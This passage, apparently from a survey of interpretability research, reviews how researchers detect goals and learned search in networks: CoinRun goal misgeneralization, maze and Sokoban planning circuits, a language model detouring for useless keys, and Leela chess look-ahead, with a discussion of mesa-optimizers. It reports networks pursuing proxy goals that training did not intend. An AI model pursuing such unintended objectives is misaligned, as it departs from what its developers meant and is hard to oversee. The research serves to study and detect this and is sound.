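Moving the coin rules out one goal but leaves others, such as reaching the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable, and the character ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. "Move right" therefore explains its behaviour better than "reach the wall". Another network had learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When the researchers gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

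Something useful only as a means can also become a goal. In a third game, the network earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so picking up every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the network still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

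More varied training reduces the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the CoinRun network much more likely to pursue the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a network trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level could find them anywhere. An investigator should first check what varied during training, because training provides no signal for distinguishing between goals that always coincided.

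### Scoring behaviour against a possible goal

Researchers have also tried to measure how strongly behaviour points to a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict an agent's actions if we assume that it pursues a certain goal than if we guess at random. For each level of success at the goal, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it. They then use whichever of these behaviours best predicts the agent. For a single choice between n actions, the score is

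average log p(action) − log(1/n)

where p is the probability that the best prediction gives to the action the agent takes.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the score is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how well the goal predicts behaviour, whether the agent seeks or avoids it.

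If the goal is unknown, the investigator can score many possible goals and keep the one that scores highest, but this may not be the goal that training rewarded. MacDermott and colleagues show this in a small grid where an agent could earn the reward on any of several neighbouring squares. The best policy went to the nearest ones, so a narrower goal that included only those squares predicted the agent's moves better than the true reward did. They also proved that if an agent's actions affect a result only through some intermediate state, the agent scores at least as high for that state as for the result, so a high score does not show whether the state is the agent's goal or only a step toward it.

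In CoinRun's training levels, the goals "get the coin" and "reach the end" would get the same score because they predict the same moves. Their scores can differ only if the investigator includes levels where they predict different moves.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure something else, which is how much of its ability a model uses for a goal it has been given. A model can fail at a task because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't fully apply it. To separate these, they test the skills individually, estimate how well the model would do if it used them fully, and calculate

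goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of skills − random result)

In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gives noisy readings. If random choices produce towers of 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and it actually builds towers of 16 cm, its score is 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, all from early 2025 or before, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. These models took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. One wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then went ahead after measuring each one once. Newer models may well score higher, but a low score should be interpreted the same way. The tests cover only the goal in the prompt, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge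 that training may also have taught models to keep their answers short or finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early could therefore be pursuing one of those goals very effectively.

### What behaviour cannot settle

Even if we know an agent's goal and have unlimited observations of its behaviour in one environment, we may be unable to predict what it will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for agents that choose the best action according to an internal model of the world. They assume this model correctly predicts the effects of each action in the environment where we observe the agent.

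One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, to maximise recovery. Recovery also depends on a patient's blood pressure. We want to know which treatment the AI will choose for patients whose blood pressure a second drug keeps at a fixed level. Two internal models fit all the observations equally well but disagree about these patients:

| Internal model | Recovery with A | Recovery with B | Choice |
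|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second | 80% | 40% | A |

The observations narrow the possibilities a little. The AI could expect B's recovery rate to be anywhere from 40 percentage points below A's to 80 points above it. In other cases, the observations can rule out an action completely, especially if the new circumstances were already common in the data. But if we know only that something about the environment will change, and not how, no amount of behaviour in the original environment can rule out any action.

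The prediction is harder still if the AI has learned a substitute goal. Bellot and colleagues show that, without some assumption about how the substitute relates to the intended goal, we can't use behaviour to narrow down the AI's preferences in the new environment. Suppose instead that at least 90% of patients who have recovered by the intended measure have also recovered by the AI's own measure. The possible difference between B and A then runs from −64 to +82 points, wider than before but still informative.

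Observing the agent in more environments narrows the range of goals that could explain its behaviour, which is why the passable wall in CoinRun was useful. But these experiments only distinguish between goals the investigator thought of. An investigator who could find the goal inside the network would not need to guess which environments to try.

### Moving the goal inside a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to identify the goal of a network that Langosco's team had trained to guide a mouse to cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse reached it in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. It was more likely to go to cheese that was nearby. Straight-line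 distance seemed to matter as well as the number of steps, although a planner comparing routes should normally use only the number of steps.

The researchers examined 128 channels about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of them, the activations marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from other mazes. This changed the most likely move at the junction in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. These channels therefore affect the choice mostly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

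The researchers then took the cheese out of the maze and edited the position directly by setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move along the direct route to the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

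These figures are probabilities per move, not success rates for whole routes. If every move on a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete the route without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the path to the top right corner, and moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

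The experiment shows that the mouse's course depends on an internal marker that an investigator can move. Whether this marker represents a goal is less clear, because it may only record where the cheese is. In many mazes, subtracting the activations that the cheese produces had the same effect as hiding the cheese, but adding them a second time did not make the mouse seek it more. An investigator could test what the marker represents in mazes where the mouse ignores the cheese and goes to the corner. The marker should be at the corner if it represents the goal, and at the cheese if it only records the cheese's location.

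Redirecting the mouse also does not prove that the network searches, since stored responses to each cheese position would produce the same result. A more informative test would be to move the marker behind a wall, so that the correct first step leads away from the marker. If the mouse takes that step in many unfamiliar mazes, simple attraction toward the marker cannot explain its behaviour.

### A language model and a useless key

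In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes and edits. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model received the whole grid as text, which marked its own position, the walls and the goal, and it reasoned in writing before each move.

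On average, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model did not rely on a preference for certain directions or layouts.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. It made few non-optimal moves in these grids, but 75% of them were toward the key. In another grid, two routes were equally short and one passed over a useless key, which the model picked up in 67.3% of runs.

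Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may associate keys with progress in games. But the prompt explained that keys open doors and that the model must fetch the key first if a door is in the way, so the model might have misapplied this instruction. When two routes are equally short, picking up the key on one of them also adds no steps, so it doesn't conflict with the stated goal. The researchers could test the instruction's role by repeating the experiment with a prompt that describes the key as a decoration.

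To find out what the model represented, researchers trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A small nonlinear probe was right for about 70% of squares, and for 75.7% in 11 × 11 grids, where a linear probe was right for only 39.1%. The decoded maps usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions, within two steps on average, but often missed walls.

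The researchers used these maps to test whether the model's mistakes made sense given how it seemed to represent the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal in the decoded one. They take this as a sign that many mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. However, in a fairly open grid, two of the four directions are often optimal, so a map with random errors would also make many wrong moves look optimal. The figure was highest in grids with few walls (88.4%) and lowest in full mazes (37.4%). A better baseline would be maps that have equally large errors but are unrelated to the model's activations.

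Another probe tried to read the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it could not use its earlier guesses to work out later ones. The information it could read changed as the model reasoned:

| What the probes read | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square (11 × 11 grids) | about 75% correct | about 60% correct |
| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |

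Before the model reasoned, the probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would do so in only 0.1%, but this is a weak baseline because routes often continue in a straight line. A probe that detected only the general direction of the goal would also beat it. After the model reasoned, the probe did better on sequences of up to four moves but worse on longer ones. The model seems to replace a rough picture of the grid and route with a clearer representation of its next move.

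The researchers also tried to change the model's moves by copying in activations from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different position. None of the 456 single-layer edits changed the move. Editing all layers at once always changed it, provided the edit was made at the text of the grid or just before the answer. But neither of these edits isolates a representation of the goal, because replacing the grid's activations in every layer is almost the same as giving the model another grid, and an edit just before the answer may insert the move from the other grid.

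To show that the model uses what the probes read, the researchers would need to change the goal's position in the model's internal map without altering the rest of the map. Both the decoded route and the model's moves should then change. A similar edit could test whether the key was attracting the model. This would be the case if suppressing the model's representation of the key stopped the detours but left its path to the goal intact.

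### Values that guide learning instead of choice

Even if a signal tracks how good each outcome is, a separate test is needed to show that the system uses it to choose. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* shows why. In the rat version of the two-step task, a rat chooses one port but gets its water at another. It should therefore use the values of the choice ports to make its next choice and the value of the outcome port to learn from the result.

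*Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* reports recordings of 477 units (single neurons or small groups) in the orbitofrontal cortex of six rats. When a rat reached the outcome port, 36% of the units reflected the value of that port, but only 7% reflected the difference in value between the two choice ports. The researchers also used light to silence the region in nine other rats. Silencing it around the time of the outcome weakened the signature of planning on the next trial, but silencing it after the outcome, until the next choice, had no detectable effect.

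The rats' choices point to a problem with learning. Earlier rewards influenced their next choice less, while the latest reward kept its influence. This would be expected if the rats lost their old estimate for a port, which summarises earlier trials, while updating it. When the researchers instead disrupted the choice values in a computer model of the task, the influence of all past rewards fell.

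In other experiments, where mice or monkeys chose between drinks of different flavours, disrupting the orbitofrontal cortex did change the choice on the same trial. The difference may come from the task or the species. Still, someone who had only recorded the value signals in the two-step task could easily have concluded that the rats used them to choose.

The CoinRun network contains a similar mismatch. Besides choosing moves, it produces an estimate of future reward, which the training process uses to judge those moves. Langosco and colleagues found that this estimate was highest just to the left of the end wall, and that the coin's presence made no discernible difference. An investigator who treated the estimate as the network's goal would have expected the character to stop at the wall, but it ran through the wall every time. The value-like signals in the Sokoban network therefore need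 a causal test as well.

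## A Sokoban network traced from behaviour to weights

Researchers have applied most of the tests described so far to one kind of network that plays Sokoban. Their evidence ranges from the effect of extra thinking time to the specific weights that select one route over another. It is the most complete case for search in a network that nobody designed to search.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the level becomes unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. Greedy play often fails because putting the nearest box on the nearest target can block the way to the others.

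In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues built their network from standard parts. Its core has three layers with 32 channels each, and each channel has one activation for every square of the board. To update a square, a layer combines the activations on that square and its eight neighbours using a small grid of weights called a kernel, which is the same for every square. The network runs all three layers three times before each move. Each pass through the three layers is called a tick, and the activations carry over between ticks and between moves.

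The researchers trained the network with a model-free method, giving it neither the rules of the game nor a mechanism for simulating moves. It earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, lost 1 for removing a box from a target, and received a small penalty for every step. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels, while three networks with built-in planning mechanisms solved between 56% and 84%. It also performed well on levels with seven boxes, although it had trained on levels with four.

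Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They argued that a planner should handle new situations, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time to compute. Their network met all three criteria. These criteria are a sensible way to compare agents, but meeting them does not rule out that a network uses very good heuristics rather than search.

### Thinking time and pacing

To test the effect of thinking time, Guez and colleagues made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved by about 5 percentage points. A simpler recurrent network, whose activations were not laid out like the board, did not improve.

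Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network and found a gain of 4.7 points from six thinking steps. The extra time mainly prevented early mistakes. Without it, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too soon in levels that it solved only with thinking time.

The network also paused without being made to. Near the start of a level, it sometimes walked in a small circle back to the same square without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles, most of which began in the first five steps. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the network then followed the path it had originally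 taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

The researchers also retrained the network, letting it stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller that penalty was, the more the network stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total time it spent in cycles of either kind stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that training favoured the pauses because they gave a calculation time to finish. The network may still pause out of habit, however. A probe for whether it was currently in a cycle did only slightly better than always predicting that it was, so there is little sign that the network represents its own pauses.

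The plans that probes could read from the network improved about 60% faster during cycles than at comparable moments outside them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the plans were worse when cycles began and so had more room to improve.

### Why extra time does not prove search

Extra time helps any unfinished calculation, whether or not it compares options. The tree-climbing transformer from an earlier section can climb further when it has more layers, but it never has to choose between routes. In the Sokoban network, a kernel passes information only one square at a time. The layers update nine times per move, so detailed information about a box eight squares away takes most of those updates to arrive. A stored rule such as "don't fill this target while there is a box behind it" would therefore also work better after a pause.

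Taufeeque and colleagues found little relationship between the thinking time a level required and the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve it. This is evidence against a search that resembles A*, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of search. A network that extends many routes at once could quickly solve some levels on which A* examines many positions.

A better test predicts how much extra time each level should need. Bush and colleagues built levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and another target at its entrance with a second box next to it. Greedily pushing the second box onto the nearby target sealed the corridor and made the level unsolvable. If the network works backward from the far end, longer corridors should take more thinking time. For four corridor lengths, from 2 to 14 squares, the network needed zero, one, two and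 three thinking steps respectively to solve at least half the levels of each length.

The stored rule could produce the same pattern, because information about the far box also takes longer to travel down a longer corridor. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers had to look at what the network represented while it waited.

### Routes drawn on the board

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two things about every square. The first was whether the agent would step onto the square later in the level and, if so, from which direction. The second was whether it would push a box off the square and, if so, which way. Each prediction had five possible values, the four directions and "never". If the agent would step onto a square or push a box off it more than once, only the next time counted.

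Each linear probe read only the 32 activations at one square in one layer. These probes did far better than probes that read the same square of the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares helped the raw-board probes much more than the network probes. The network therefore seems to store what will happen on a square at the matching position in its grid of activations.

The raw-board comparison is not very demanding, because one square, or even nine, contains little information about distant boxes and targets. Bush and colleagues also trained new probes on copies of the network saved during training. The probes' accuracy rose mostly early in training, at around the same stage as the network became able to benefit from thinking time. This links the representations to training, but the copies also played differently, so the probes had different behaviour to predict.

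The researchers drew the probes' outputs on the board as arrows, which joined into routes from boxes to targets. They then gave the network five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, in each of 1,000 levels. Over those ticks, the arrows predicted the agent's later actions with steadily increasing accuracy. This shows that the plan develops gradually, but the same improvement would appear in a network that fills in a single route.

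The evidence that the network evaluates plans came from examples in levels the researchers designed by hand. In some, the arrows first traced a short route that would have trapped the agent, then changed to a longer route that worked. In others, they first pointed two boxes to the same target, then pointed one elsewhere. In the corridor levels, the arrows spread backward from the far end, and the greedy push disappeared from the plan once the arrows reached the entrance.

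The researchers also changed the walls after the network had started planning. When they added a wall that blocked the planned route, the arrows moved to another route in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows changed in only three of five. The network's weights were frozen and walls had never moved during training, so the successes are evidence for the fifth part of the claim, that the choice adapts.

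These examples show what the network can do, but not how often it does it. Taufeeque and colleagues found a simple level where their copy kept trying to put two boxes on the same target until time ran out. The arrows can also be incomplete, because a probe picks one answer per square and would hide a second direction active on the same square.

### Making the network take the long way

To test whether the network used these representations, Bush and colleagues edited them in two types of level. In one, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one. In the other, it could push a box to a target by a short route or a long one. The researchers made 25 levels of each type, then rotated and reflected them to get 200 of each. Without the edits, the network took the short option.

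The edits used patterns that the probes had learned. At every step, the researchers added the pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had followed it. An edit counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random patterns of similar size.

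| Layer edited | Agent's path, learned pattern | Agent's path, random pattern | Box's route, learned pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns often sent the agent the long way too, and their success varied greatly from one random set to another, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The box result in the first layer is therefore fairly weak, while the results in the third layer are convincing. When the researchers left out the "never" patterns, the edits worked less well, especially for the agent's own path, where much of their effect evidently came from marking squares as unusable.

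Another edit is closer to the test recommended earlier, which checks whether changing a later step of a plan changes the first move. The researchers used 200 levels in which a greedy push would seal a corridor. The network solved none of them without thinking time. The researchers added the pattern for "the agent will step here" at the corridor entrance and left the representation of the box alone. In the second layer, this edit often led the network to push the box aside and solve the level. An edit that merely strengthened one action could not easily have this effect, because the researchers specified a later step into the corridor, not the push that had to come before it.

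Taufeeque and colleagues considered hand-made levels too easy, so they edited their own copy of the network in difficult standard levels. Editing the representation of a box's next push produced the chosen direction 49.3% of the time. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate was 82.5%. The edits seemed more likely to fail when the push would have trapped a box against a wall. Edits to the agent's own path worked much less often, with success rates of 7.1% and 20.7% on the same two measures.

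They concluded that the network has a plan and acts on it but probably does not search. They found no sign of several plans being active at once, and no place where the network stored the value of each plan. They expressed low confidence in this conclusion, and a later analysis of the same network gives good reasons to reject it.

### Reading the channels directly

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and identified 59 as "path channels". For example, high activation on a square in a "push right" channel means a box on that square will later go right. Each direction has its own channels, so two rival directions can be visible on the same square.

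Some channels mainly represent the next ten moves or so, and others represent moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. This allows the network to plan for two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the later push until the first box has gone through, and the network then transfers it to a short-term channel.

To test whether the path channels hold the plan, the researchers set the channels' stored values to zero at each step. The channels could still respond to the current board but could no longer carry anything over from earlier steps. This reduced the share of medium levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels than other channels, the researchers also tried random sets of 37 path channels, and the reduction was still 41.3%.

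They then edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take:

| Channels or probe edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, copied across the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent paths together | 88.1% |
| Box paths | 86.3% |
| Agent paths | 53.2% |
| Earlier box probe | 82.5% |
| Earlier agent probe | 20.7% |

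The two highest scores are the least informative about planning, because those channels hold the move the network is about to make. The box-path score is more informative, though it is only slightly better than the earlier probe's. The agent-path score is lower partly because the agent's path affects the next action only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the researchers did not exclude the cases where it is.

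### One box, two routes

The kernels between the path channels show how the network builds a plan. Suppose a box has to reach a target below it and to its right. It can go down then right, or right then down. Both routes are the same length, and no wall blocks either.

In the first ticks, kernels that detect boxes and targets activate the path channels around them, creating the first segments of routes at the boxes and the last segments at the targets. Other kernels then extend these segments. If "push right" is active on one square, a forward kernel activates it on the next square to the right, and a backward kernel activates it on the next square to the left. Other kernels let a route turn by passing activity from one direction's channels to another's. These are weaker than the kernels for going straight, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

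Taufeeque and colleagues show both routes active almost from the start, with "down" and "right" at similar strength on the box's own square. Short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square, so a small difference grows. As a simplified example, suppose each direction's new strength is 1.5 times its own old strength minus half its rival's. If down starts at 0.50 and right at 0.45, the difference doubles each time:

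| Round | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.425 |
| 2 | 0.575 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.675 | 0.275 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.075 |

In the real network, the competition on the box's square was over by the end of the second step. The weights slightly favour down over right, which breaks ties.

In a similar level, the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, and both routes then stayed active. This is the evidence of alternatives that was missing in 2024, since the losing route is active at first and identified weights then suppress it. The same competition could also explain why the network sometimes ignored a shorter route after a wall disappeared, since an established route would suppress a new one before it could develop.

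### How a blocked route disappears

Cases where one route fails give better evidence of evaluation than choices between equally good routes, which any tie-breaking rule could settle. At walls and other obstacles, the network produces negative activations in the path channels. The kernels that extend a route also spread these negative values back along it, which weakens the route and lets another replace it.

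Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process in a 20 × 20 level. A route growing backward from the target continued straight at a junction, turned at a wall and then hit a second wall. Negative activation spread back toward the junction, and an alternative branch grew from there until it met the route coming from the box. When the researchers made the activations at the second wall positive, the network kept the failed branch and planned a route through the wall.

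They repeated this test in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had lost more than half its strength in one step after the value at a neighbouring square turned negative. Making that value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term channels, probably because negative values in the short-term channels also come from competition between directions.

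This is strong evidence for the third part of the claim, that the network evaluates its candidates. A signal from the obstacle causes the network to drop blocked routes, and the network keeps those routes if someone reverses the signal.

The weights also explained a failure on larger boards. The network was trained only on 10 × 10 boards, counting the outer walls, and could not solve a 40 × 40 level. The activations faded after about 10 to 15 squares, so the pieces of the route never met. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by a constant made the activations last longer, and the network solved the level. The constant is 1.4 in the main text, but according to the appendix, 1.2 worked and 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop. Whichever value is correct, the researchers had predicted from the mechanism which weights to change, and changing other sets of weights did not work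 as well. The network also needed a different output stage for larger boards, because the original accepts only a fixed number of squares.

### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues say their network shows that mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer requires both a search and an explicitly represented objective.

There is good evidence that the network searches. It extends several possible routes, weakens those that fail, and acts on the one that wins. It has also learned part of a model of the game, although nobody trained it to predict the next position. Its kernels encode how a push moves a box and which moves are blocked by walls.

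This account of the search is incomplete. A player must get behind a box to push it, and Bush's examples suggest that the network allows for this, but the analysis of the kernels does not explain how. It also does not explain when the agent switches between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square can change its plan. Some of the network's choices may therefore come from unidentified heuristics.

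The objective is harder to find. The network has channels that mark the targets, and routes grow backward from them, so it represents where boxes should go. A route's strength also acts somewhat like a value, since it rises if the route connects and falls if the route hits a wall. But the network doesn't calculate a separate score for each finished plan; the same activations represent the route and determine whether it survives.

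A route's strength also does not reflect its length, even though each step reduced the reward in training, which made shorter routes better. Normally this makes little difference, because each kernel extends a route by one square at a time and a short route tends to connect first. To separate length from timing, the researchers used a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They placed both routes in the network's initial activations, each with two squares missing. Both routes connected, and the network chose the long one because its activation was stronger on arrival. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, the network chose the short route.

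The network therefore seems to favour whichever route connects first, or the more strongly connected one if both connect at the same time. This is a proxy for the preference for short routes that training rewarded, much as running right was a proxy for reaching the coin in CoinRun. The difference is harmless in ordinary levels, but a researcher who saw only these would conclude that the network was minimising the number of steps.

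Like the CoinRun network, this one produces an estimate of future reward that is used in training. A probe could predict almost all the variation in this estimate from activations averaged over the board, and Taufeeque and colleagues think such probes indirectly count the squares the agent will step on. Such a count would reflect the length of a plan the network had already made, so it is not evidence that the network scores alternative plans by length before choosing one.

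It is reasonable to call the network a searcher, and also a mesa-optimizer if a criterion built into the dynamics of its computation counts as an objective. Calling it a mesa-optimizer goes too far under a strict reading of the 2019 definition, because researchers have found a represented target but no represented objective function. To test how far the target markers determine the goal, researchers could move one to an empty square in the network's internal representation while leaving the board unchanged. If the markers supply the goal, new routes should grow from that square and the agent should push a box there.

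### How far the result extends

The evidence comes from separately trained copies of one architecture, so it matters whether they learned the same method. Taufeeque and colleagues analysed four more copies and found path channels and similar extension kernels in all four. Most also showed the same clear pattern of competition between directions. In the main copy, this pattern emerged after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

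Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a one-layer version of the network that runs nine times per move and a nine-layer version that runs once. They found similar evidence in a version that plays Mini PacMan, where the agent collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it, and in a Sokoban network without recurrent connections. The probing results for Mini PacMan are preliminary, and nobody has traced these other networks' methods through their weights as thoroughly.

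In Taufeeque and colleagues' non-recurrent network, probes predicted box pushes 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy, and the plan improved from layer to layer in the first half of the network. But this network cannot carry a calculation over to the next move, so thinking steps cannot help it. The thinking-time test can therefore miss a network that represents a long plan, and a network can also pass the test without searching.

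Sokoban also suits this method unusually well. The network receives the whole board as input, its layers have the same layout as the board, and the boxes and targets are obvious places to start routes. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studied agents in a less convenient setting, a world of 96 × 96 squares of which they saw only a 9 × 11 window. They had to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. They were recurrent networks trained with a model-free method, and their activations were not laid out like a map. The agents first explored each new world in widening loops, then returned fairly directly to places where they had found food. They tended to avoid food patches where they had met more predators.

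A linear decoder could predict an agent's position better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps ahead. Simmons-Edler and colleagues take this as a sign of planning, but the agents had received extra training to report their current position. Without this extra training, the decoder did no better than chance and the agents performed worse in large worlds. The information was therefore probably useful to the agents, but it did not arise from training on reward alone.

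An agent's present position can also be enough to predict its future one. An agent at the eastern edge of the world can only stay there or move away, so a decoder that detects the edge will often predict the later direction correctly. A sleeping agent will stay where it is for a while, and these agents slept about a quarter of the time. The researchers compared their decoder with a baseline that used the average distance an agent travels. A better comparison would be a decoder that receives the agent's true position and recent movements but none of the network's activations. If a decoder using the activations made better predictions than this one, the activations would contain information about where the agent was going as well as where it was.

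Even then, the result would support only the first part of the claim. The agents' choice of food patches shows that past experience affected where they went, but learned preferences could also explain that effect. To show search, researchers would have to find the patches an agent considered and rejected, then change its choice by editing its representation of one of them.

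## Look-ahead in a chess network and the case against search

Search is harder to detect in chess networks than in Sokoban networks because an opponent answers every move and pieces act across the whole board. Nobody has yet traced a chess network's full method through its weights. Most of the evidence comes from the network inside Leela Chess Zero, which plays very well without the search program it is normally used with. There is good evidence that this network represents some of its later moves, but researchers disagree about whether it compares different lines of play. In thousands of positions, it seems to find the winning line but then plays a different move.

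### A network that learns from a search

Leela's network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Each square has its own activations in every layer, and 24 attention heads per layer can copy information from any square to any other. At the end, the network scores each possible move using only the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands (the target square). It converts these scores into move probabilities, called the policy. A second output, the value, estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

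In normal play, this network guides a search program. The program follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position it has not evaluated, runs the network on it, and adds the resulting value to a running average for each move along the line. At every position on the way, it takes the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √T ÷ (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result below that move so far, P is the probability the policy gives it, N is the number of times the program has visited it, T is the total number of visits to all moves in the position, and c sets the weight of the second term. The program therefore mostly visits moves that have turned out well, but it also tries rarely visited moves to which the policy gives a high probability.

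The share of visits each move receives then becomes the policy's training target. If the program visits one move 600 times, another 150 times and a third move 50 times, training pushes the policy toward 75%, 18.75% and 6.25%. The value output learns from the result of the game. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied was trained this way on searches guided by an earlier network.

Training therefore rewards the network for reproducing in one pass the result that a search reached over many passes. The network could do this by looking ahead itself, or by storing which features of a position usually make a move rank highest in the search. In the second case, the search would be background planning and the network would be acting from habit.

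### Information from a move that has not happened

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that a network was unlikely to solve with learned rules of thumb alone. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller chess network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves, and kept only those in which Leela's network gave each of those moves at least 50%. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, so that there was one line to look for. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

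In one position, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting each side's turn as a move. If the network looks ahead, its preference for the knight move should depend on information stored at h4, even though the rook has not moved there yet.

To test this, they changed one piece on the board so that the winning move stopped working, then copied the network's activations on the changed board into its run on the original, one square at a time. They chose changes that hardly affected the small network, so that a simple heuristic would probably miss them too. They measured the effect in log odds, log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of the right move. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Apart from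 that square, the changed square and the first move's target, patching the most sensitive square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take a move from 50% to 37%.

The second line of evidence concerns an attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, that often moves this information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting the weight for this pair to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and had a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together.

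Other heads follow the way pieces move. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped the "rook heads" from carrying information out of the move's target square, except back to where the rook came from. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, blocking the heads for the relevant piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking heads for other pieces, or information from a random square, had little effect. The network therefore seems to use information about what the piece would do after it arrived.

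Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict the third move's target square from the network's activations, given the first move's target square. Using activations after layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. A smaller trained network would have been a harder baseline to beat, because it might encode which squares usually suit a follow-up move without working out the particular sequence of moves.

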